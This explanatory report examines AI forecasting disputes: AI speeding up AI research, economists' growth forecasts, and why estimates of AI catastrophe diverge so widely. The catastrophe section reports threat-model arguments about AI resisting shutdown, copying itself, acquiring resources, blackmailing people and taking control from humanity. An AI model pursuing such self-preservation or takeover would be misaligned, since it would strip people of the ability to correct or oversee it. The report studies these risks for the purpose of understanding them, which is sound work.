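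They may be using different standards. In the newspaper's account, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas Anthropic uses the term for AI that builds its successor on its own. AI could help scientists a great deal without changing the overall pace of research if research problems were getting harder at the same time. The lab may also have sped up since October, but one remark in an interview is weak evidence of that.

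Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up the research. Wiblin points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks and has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived and AI was doing little of the research. Anthropic later made six months' worth of progress in three months with Mythos Preview, but over the next two months the pace returned to normal, even though staff were using the model in their research. Wiblin thinks the jump came largely from the model's size. METR's November estimate, that AI caused most of the acceleration, covers a longer period.

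### From faster coding to faster research

Coding is only part of AI research, so a given uplift for coders produces a smaller speed-up overall. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast, their work overall becomes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. This is already happening at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

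The effect shrinks further on the way to better AI. This calculation uses the square-root rule for computing power and assumes that the supply of chips grows at its usual rate:

| Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding | 4 times |
| All research labour, if coding was half of it | 1.6 times |
| Software progress, if labour and computing power matter equally | 1.3 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.1 times |

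Some of these inputs are made up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests they are too pessimistic. If AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculated, software progress must be about 2.5 times as fast as usual. Under the square-root rule, that would require research labour to be more than six times as productive, well above the fourfold gain staff reported in March. Perhaps computing power limits research less than the rule implies, or AI has improved a lot since the spring. Otherwise, something besides AI must account for more of the acceleration.

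Time saved can also exaggerate the value of the work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but might never have built it without AI. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years, but Anthropic counts this as work that would not otherwise have happened. Anthropic partly avoided the problem in its staff poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

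Coding uplift doesn't include choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic tested this skill with 129 research sessions in which a human had taken an unhelpful detour. Given the work up to that point, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of cases, as judged by another copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended. In 127 sessions where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If AI chose experiments better than people do, it could ease the shortage of chips, because researchers would use fewer of them on bad ideas.

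### Rejected, discounted or overlooked?

Survey respondents who give late dates for AGI might reject the loop, expect it to be weak, or not have considered it. The pilot fits best with their expecting it to be weak. Superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when told to assume that AI could handle month-long research projects, and people who rejected the loop would have had no reason to do that. But the specialists still gave only about a one-in-five chance on that assumption, so they must have expected something to hold progress back, at least until 2029. The superforecasters who stayed sceptical even about AI that could replace human researchers come closest to rejecting the loop.

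Some panellists may not have considered whether AI will speed up AI research when they gave their dates for AGI. The Wave 8 question defined AGI by tasks, price and availability, which would not prompt them to think about automated research. A late date is also compatible with expecting a large speed-up. Someone who thinks AI will need 20 years to become a competent researcher could give a date around 2050 and still expect an intelligence explosion soon afterwards.

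An experiment could test whether panellists overlooked the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, rejected it, or expect it to happen late. Before asking for AGI dates, the organisers could ask a random half of the panel when AI will do most AI research and how much faster progress would then become. If that half gave earlier AGI dates, the others had probably overlooked the speed-up. The organisers could then ask everyone how long AGI would take to arrive after AI could replace human researchers. The answers would distinguish panellists who reject the speed-up from those who expect it late.

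Testing the sceptics' view requires data from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks, which make up most of the existing evidence, may not reflect how far companies have automated research. It would be more useful to track software efficiency alongside the chips and staff used to improve it. If efficiency doubled faster and faster while computing power grew at its usual rate, the feedback loop from AI to AI research would be above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI did more and more of the work but progress didn't speed up, rising difficulty or a shortage of chips would be offsetting the gains. Progress between large training runs is especially informative, because a jump in model size cannot explain it.

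Better trials would help with the first link in the chain. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse to work without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would give the keenest AI users even more reason not to take part.

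## Do forecasters disagree about AI's progress or about its economic effects?

Forecasters disagree about both, and each disagreement makes the other matter more. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while some writers on transformative AI discuss growth of about 30%. That gap mostly reflects disagreement about AI's economic effects. But published growth models also give very different results depending on how much work their authors expect AI to do.

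### The same AI, different growth rates

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
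- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human, but it did not have to be in use yet. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%.

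The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in the United States.

| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger under the economists' rapid-progress forecast than under their overall forecast. At 30% annual growth, the economy would gain that much in ten months. Even the AI experts' forecasts are much closer to the economists' than to 30%. The historical data shown on the survey screen can hardly explain such a large gap.

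### Dividing up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues then tried to test whether economists disagree more about what AI will be able to do or about what it will do to the economy. They used variance, a measure of how spread out values are.

Each economist had given a low, middle and high forecast for growth, once overall and once for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers. Using each economist's probability of rapid progress, they then worked out what that person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. Finally, they pooled all the curves and divided the total variance into four parts:

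| Source of variance | Growth in 2025–2029 | Growth in 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which level AI will reach | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. This fits a later report that hundreds of economists found AI's effects very hard to foresee (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

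About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement is about economic growth at a given level of AI. The researchers concluded that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. Similarly, for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the total variance and disagreement about AI's abilities for 0.2%.

### Why the capability share is so small

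These economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a 60% chance or more, and another quarter gave it 16.8% or less. The 0.3% share is small mainly because they think AI's progress will make little difference to growth.

In this method, the variance from disagreement about capability is

(spread in the probabilities of rapid progress)² × (extra growth from rapid progress)²

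where the spread is a standard deviation and the extra growth is the group's average. The published results imply a spread of about 8 percentage points and extra growth of about one point, so the variance is

0.08² × 1² = 0.0064

The total variance is 2.23, so this is about 0.3% of it. Disagreement about effects contributes 0.36.

Now suppose the economists kept the same probabilities but all thought that rapid progress would add 27 points to growth, bringing it to about 30%. Disagreement about capability would then contribute

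0.08² × 27² ≈ 4.7

or 13 times as much as the measured disagreement about effects. The two would be equal if rapid progress added 7.5 points. The same economists, with the same views on AI's progress, would therefore seem to disagree mainly about capability if they expected AI to have a larger effect.

The dates in the survey cause another problem. The first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, but AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the level described in the scenario. Even someone who expects such an AI to transform the economy might expect little of that change by 2029. The survey also asks for a growth forecast for the late 2040s, but the scenarios don't specify what AI can do after 2030. Two economists might both assume slow progress to 2030, while one expects AGI in 2035 and the other expects it never to arrive. The method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts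 as disagreement about AI's economic effects.

The method also combines slow and moderate progress, because the researchers didn't ask for low and high forecasts in those scenarios. It therefore also counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. If the probabilities of slow progress have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, separating the two scenarios would raise the capability share by only about one percentage point.

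Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines mental work with robotics, and "rapid" has no upper limit, so one person might imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more capable. The researchers think the problem is small because the written answers suggest that people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. But if many economists imagined weaker robots than the scenario describes, part of their disagreement with people who expect 30% growth is about AI's capabilities.

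The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Some AI experts had forecast growth well above that. The cap hides some disagreement about economic effects, but it also reduces the extra growth forecast under rapid AI progress, which makes disagreement about capability look less important. It is unclear which of these distortions is larger.

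Other evidence supports a narrower version of the researchers' conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had only slightly higher growth forecasts overall. When the expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, it gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts changed little. Persuading these forecasters that AI will advance quickly would therefore do little to change their growth forecasts.

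### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points. The other two are 18 and 30 points, and both come from models in which AI eventually does every task. Cunningham, an economist, concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts with the question of which jobs AI can automate. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion and reject it.

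The 18-point estimate is the strongest support for Cunningham, because Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh changed AI's abilities while keeping the same economic model. In their baseline scenario, AI can do all work within 20 years and growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year. In another scenario, tasks can get complex without limit, so AI never automates all of them and the economy continues much as usual.

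Karger and colleagues did the reverse, holding AI's abilities roughly fixed and comparing people with different economic views. A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. It treats the economists' medians for the late 2040s as averages and compares them with the forecast of someone who is certain of rapid progress and expects it to bring 30% growth.

| Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid progress has the effect economists expect | Growth if rapid progress brings 30% growth |
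|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 3.5% | 30% |

Becoming certain of rapid progress raises expected growth by only one percentage point for someone who shares the economists' view of its effects, but by almost 24 points for someone who expects rapid progress to bring 30% growth. Most of the gap between 2.5% and 30% growth appears only when beliefs about both progress and its effects change, so it can't be divided neatly into a part due to capability and a part due to effects.

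### Acemoglu's estimate and GATE

The lowest and highest of Cunningham's 14 estimates show how these beliefs combine. The lowest comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each.

Acemoglu takes 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years:

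20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks

Acemoglu estimates that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. He takes into account that labour is only a little over half of total costs, and estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. He then lowers the total to less than 0.53% because AI may help less with tasks that are hard to learn.

If AI could profitably do every task, and the saving per task stayed the same, the gain would be about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. That is 20 times Acemoglu's estimate but still far below 30% a year, because the formula counts each cost saving only once. The theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the economy.

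The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *GATE*, in which world output is growing 30% a year by 2035 with the default settings. In the model, AI eventually does every task, and the economy can add more AI workers by building more chips. Those workers produce more output, part of which pays for further chips and better AI, so a shortage of human workers limits growth less and less.

| Assumption | Acemoglu | GATE's default settings |
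|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI takes over | 4.6% within ten years | All of them eventually |
| Benefit from automating a task | 27% lower labour cost | Far more work, done by a growing number of AI workers |
| Reinvestment in AI | Not part of the productivity estimate | Output pays for more chips and better AI |
| Result | 0.07% a year | 30% a year by 2035 |

GATE also depends on enormous investment. According to Cunningham, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Five large American technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, together spent about $450 billion on capital investment that year.

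The model reaches such a high figure because an imaginary planner makes all the decisions, knows that full automation is coming and invests accordingly. Real investors who doubt that it is coming would spend less, which would delay automation. When users add uncertainty to the model, investment tends to fall.

GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thinks growth like that will take longer, and he allows for the model being wrong. The model leaves out possible shortages of training data and treats physical work much like mental work, both of which could make its growth estimates too high. But it also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make them too low.

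### Tasks that stay scarce

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When it is below one, having plenty of one kind cannot fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a factory with unlimited designs produces nothing if no one can assemble them. GATE's default is about 0.6 and Acemoglu uses 0.5, so the two models treat scarce tasks similarly. They differ on how many such tasks will remain.

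The table uses GATE's formula to show how much this matters. It assumes that AI does some share of tasks in unlimited amounts while humans do the rest, and gives the resulting increase in the economy's effective supply of labour, which combines human and AI work.

| Share of tasks AI does | Workers cannot change tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
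| Half | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times |

Automating half of all tasks over 20 years would increase effective labour by about 5.5% a year if workers couldn't switch tasks. Automating 90% over the same period would increase it by about 34% a year if workers could switch freely. Output could grow just as quickly if the supply of buildings and machines kept up. By default, workers in GATE can switch freely, which is the more optimistic choice.

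The table also shows why vague wording in the economics survey could matter. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks. Two economists could share every economic assumption and still expect very different growth if one takes "most" to mean half and the other takes it to mean 90%. Regulation can also keep tasks scarce, for example by requiring a human judge or lawyer.

### How long adoption takes

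The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, like that of electricity, cars and personal computers.

Slow adoption can make even a very large change look ordinary. Suppose AI will eventually triple the size of the economy:

| Time until AI has its full effect | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 11.6 points |
| 20 years | 5.6 points |
| 40 years | 2.8 points |

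The economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s is only one percentage point higher if AI progresses rapidly than it is overall. With one extra point a year, AI would take more than a century to triple the economy. Slow adoption alone therefore probably doesn't explain their forecasts, unless they expect AI to spread much more slowly than electricity did. Many probably also expect a smaller final effect or other obstacles. In their written answers, they mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and possible social unrest caused by AI.

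The survey also asked what share of working hours would involve generative AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 24.2% in 2030 and 62% in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33% in 2050. These answers suggest slow adoption, but they are hard to interpret because when AI takes over a job completely, nobody works those hours any more and they drop out of the figure.

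Past technologies may also be a poor guide to AI that can do most human work. Companies needed people to redesign their factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the redesign needed to put it to use, as it does in *AI 2027*. It would still have to wait for permits, power plants and customers.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Today, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because the economy still has the same number of workers. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would roughly double output, and the economy could grow as fast as it could build more of them:

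growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

As a made-up example, suppose each dollar of machines produces 60 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 60% of that, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. Growth is then

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 26%

If each dollar of machines produces only 30 cents, growth falls to 8%. Full automation can therefore lead to very different growth rates, depending on how productive the machines are and how much of their output goes into building more machines.

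In this example, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if AI also does research that makes the machines more productive. Raising output from 60 to 90 cents would increase growth from 26% to 44%. Faster growth would pay for more research, which could raise productivity again. Karger and colleagues cite a review by their co-author Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which covers models where automating both production and research makes growth accelerate in this way. AI's effect on AI research is only one part of this process, which also includes better medicines, materials and factories.

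GATE does not include this wider effect on research, partly because including it could make growth accelerate without limit, which the model can't easily handle. Its 30% growth comes from building more AI workers and improving chips and software. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require AI to transform every field of science, although automating research more widely would make it more likely.

Accelerating growth could still run into limits. New ideas may become harder to find, and land and raw materials would remain scarce even if labour became abundant. Governments may restrict what AI can do, and companies may hesitate to use systems they cannot trust to pursue the right goals. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on GATE, weighed such obstacles in a separate review. The two put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, assuming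 that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

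## Why do estimates of catastrophe differ so much?

Forecasters can agree that AI will probably surpass people at most mental work this century and still differ more than a hundredfold on the chance that it destroys humanity. In 2023, two groups discussed the question for two months and ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe and different expectations about how fast AI will advance. Much of the rest comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI would have dangerous goals and whether people could correct it in time.

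### Why the tournament changed so few minds

After four months of paid debate in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. Karger and colleagues say this gap would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, because people who do that should usually move closer as they share what they know. They say it is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

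Two results fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The first result could also arise without a search for confirmation, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The second is harder to explain without one. A search for confirmation could also have kept the superforecasters' estimates low.

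Some of the disagreement may come from broader views about how fragile humanity is. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher estimates of catastrophe from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The groups also had different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

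Participants who commented on the results mostly blamed the format. One said they had often changed their mind in conversation but never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another suspected that strong team identities made both sides stubborn.

### A second attempt

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that dealt with several of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

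The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

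The forecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
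| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the most worried sceptic ended with a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The six seem to have responded to news at least as much as to the sceptics' arguments.

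Misunderstanding probably did not cause the deadlock, since each group could summarise most of the other's case well. Lack of effort probably did not cause it either, at least among the sceptics. But the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the study cannot show how easily a typical forecaster would change their mind.

### What could change their minds by 2030?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might shift people's estimates, and turned the best into forecasting questions. The strongest question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, will find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

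Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the effect on one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities. The gap they should expect after 2030 is therefore

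0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael worries less.

The figure is small partly for mathematical reasons. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal today's. A sceptic can therefore be open to evidence and still expect to remain sceptical. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found these abilities. Several surprises together might shift estimates further, but the organisers asked about each event separately.

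For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters as a group reached 5%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but most sceptics would ignore that. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though loyalty to their peers is another possible explanation.

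Even if the two groups agreed about economic growth, they could still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Explosive growth could mean that AI has become powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people have learned to control it.

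### What counts as a catastrophe?

A disaster that leaves a few million survivors may not count as an existential catastrophe. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 to 31 percentage points.

The groups' estimates were much closer together for a broader set of outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

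| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because each is a separate median. Sceptics think AI could well go badly wrong, but they expect this to take longer and to leave more people alive. The similar totals are weak evidence of agreement because nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000.

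The sceptics and the concerned group disagree less about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 through deliberate human misuse were 0.03% and 0.5%, respectively. For AI causing extinction intentionally, the medians were 0.02% and 12%.

Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) defines these outcomes to include more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Fraud might come close to the $100 billion threshold if losses spread over many crimes count. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting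 Research Institute's expert panel gives a one-in-four chance that Americans will report at least $93 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031.

### How much does the speed of AI progress explain?

In Wave 9, the same panel forecast the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
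|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts expected it to raise the risk from AI, but not the combined risk from other causes. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. That leaves about 5% for all other causes in either scenario, although some panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other threats that nobody can separate them.

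The forecasts for 2100 make it possible to estimate how much beliefs about speed matter. If q is someone's chance of rapid progress, and anything less counts as slow, then

chance of catastrophe = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

A person who gives rapid progress a 15% chance arrives at a 3.2% chance of catastrophe, and a person who gives it 60% arrives at 6.8%. This 3.6-point difference is a little over a third of the ten-point gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament. Disagreement about speed could explain at most eight points, and only if one side were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress.

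Speed explains even less of the gap in the adversarial collaboration. An eight-point difference would be about a quarter of that 31-point gap. The concerned group's forecast of 32% is also more than three times the panel's forecast for rapid progress, even though it is for a much deadlier event.

This calculation probably understates how much timing matters, because "slow" progress to 2030 is compatible with AGI arriving in 2040 or never, and a world without AGI should be considerably safer.

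### From capable AI to lasting loss of control

AI would cause a catastrophe on its own only if developers built systems capable of overpowering humanity, those systems had goals that conflict with human survival, people failed to correct them, and the loss of control lasted. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, the two groups could disagree by a factor of only five or six on each of three of these steps and still differ by a factor of 170 overall.

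The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts barely differ on whether capable AI will arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics' best argument is that the last few per cent of tasks may be the hardest, as with self-driving cars, and that robots will lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people build such AI by 2100 but do not deploy it widely. The concerned group replied that AI would speed up its own development, and could get physical work done by paying or blackmailing people. Difficult tasks could plausibly delay a takeover by decades, but a delay of four centuries needs a more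 durable obstacle, such as effective human control.

The groups disagree more about AI's goals. The concerned group relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it could harm people without hating them. Training might also fail to reveal the problem, because an AI can behave well on its training tasks while learning a goal that leads it to act differently elsewhere.

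Sceptics answered that this shows only what is possible. They argued that few of the goals an AI might have require killing everyone, that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human data may absorb human values. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15% but still gave a low overall estimate. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, asking who would go to the trouble of hunting down every last one. The concerned group instead compared humans to the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Which comparison fits better depends on how much humans would be in the AI's way. Since people run the power stations and could build a rival AI, an ambitious system would have more reason to deal with them than people have to exterminate cockroaches. But it might do so by bargaining or taking control, neither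 of which requires extinction.

Sceptics could cite recent history as evidence that people would correct problems with AI. One compared humanity to an immune system. When an AI does something bad, people respond, so an early accident makes a later disaster less likely. The concerned answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that competition rewards companies for taking risks. There has since been some support for each side. The panel's median expert now sees a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but only after their release.

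Even the concerned group was unsure whether a warning would raise or lower the risk. In quick forecasts of about ten minutes, its median estimate rose to 37% if AI caused two deadly accidents, the second worse than the first. In longer forecasts on a similar question, the median fell to 17%. Such accidents would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting. Similarly, one sceptic said his own low estimate depended partly on other people being worried enough to work on safety.

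For the last step, sceptics stressed how hard it is to kill everyone. One noted that more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea live by subsistence. The concerned replied that an AI could take years to prepare, winning public support and changing how people live until few remained out of reach. This dispute explains only a small part of the gap, because sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI kills even 60% of humanity.

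If AI had lasting control of the world but people lived comfortably, the study also would not count this as an existential catastrophe. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore happen without making the sceptics' forecasts wrong.

### Who has to prove what?

Both groups multiplied probabilities, but they started from opposite assumptions about what happens by default. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument when they listed that group's best points.

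A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how much the starting point matters. Blake doubted that current safeguards were good enough and was unsure whether better ones would come in time, but still put the risk at a fraction of 1%. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless futures nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all of those. Blake's position makes sense if humanity's long survival is a good guide to the future, but that record is much better evidence about familiar dangers, such as disease and war, than about sharing the planet with something more intelligent.

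Another commenter thought sceptics have the easier case because they can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory. A third replied that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good records counts heavily against this one. But the organisers had chosen these forecasters for their scepticism. Track records do not clearly favour the sceptics either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the tournament questions settled by mid-2025.

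A single percentage also does not show how much of an estimate rests on evidence. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and more thought about the die will not narrow that range. Sceptics who want to see dangerous behaviour before they worry are in effect counting only the known star, while people who are concerned also count the sides that nobody has been able to check.

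People can disagree about the probability and still agree about what to do. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Some of the sceptics held similar views, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

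## Which forecasts have been more accurate so far?

Almost every group underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, and superforecasters and the public were usually furthest off. AI experts and people who already expected AGI soon came closer. There is less evidence on forecasts of AI's social effects, and it is more mixed. Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts of AGI and catastrophe.

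### AI and climate in the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Some of the largest surprises were about AI. Language models scored much higher than most participants expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to these results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

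| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual result a higher probability every time. On MATH, their probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

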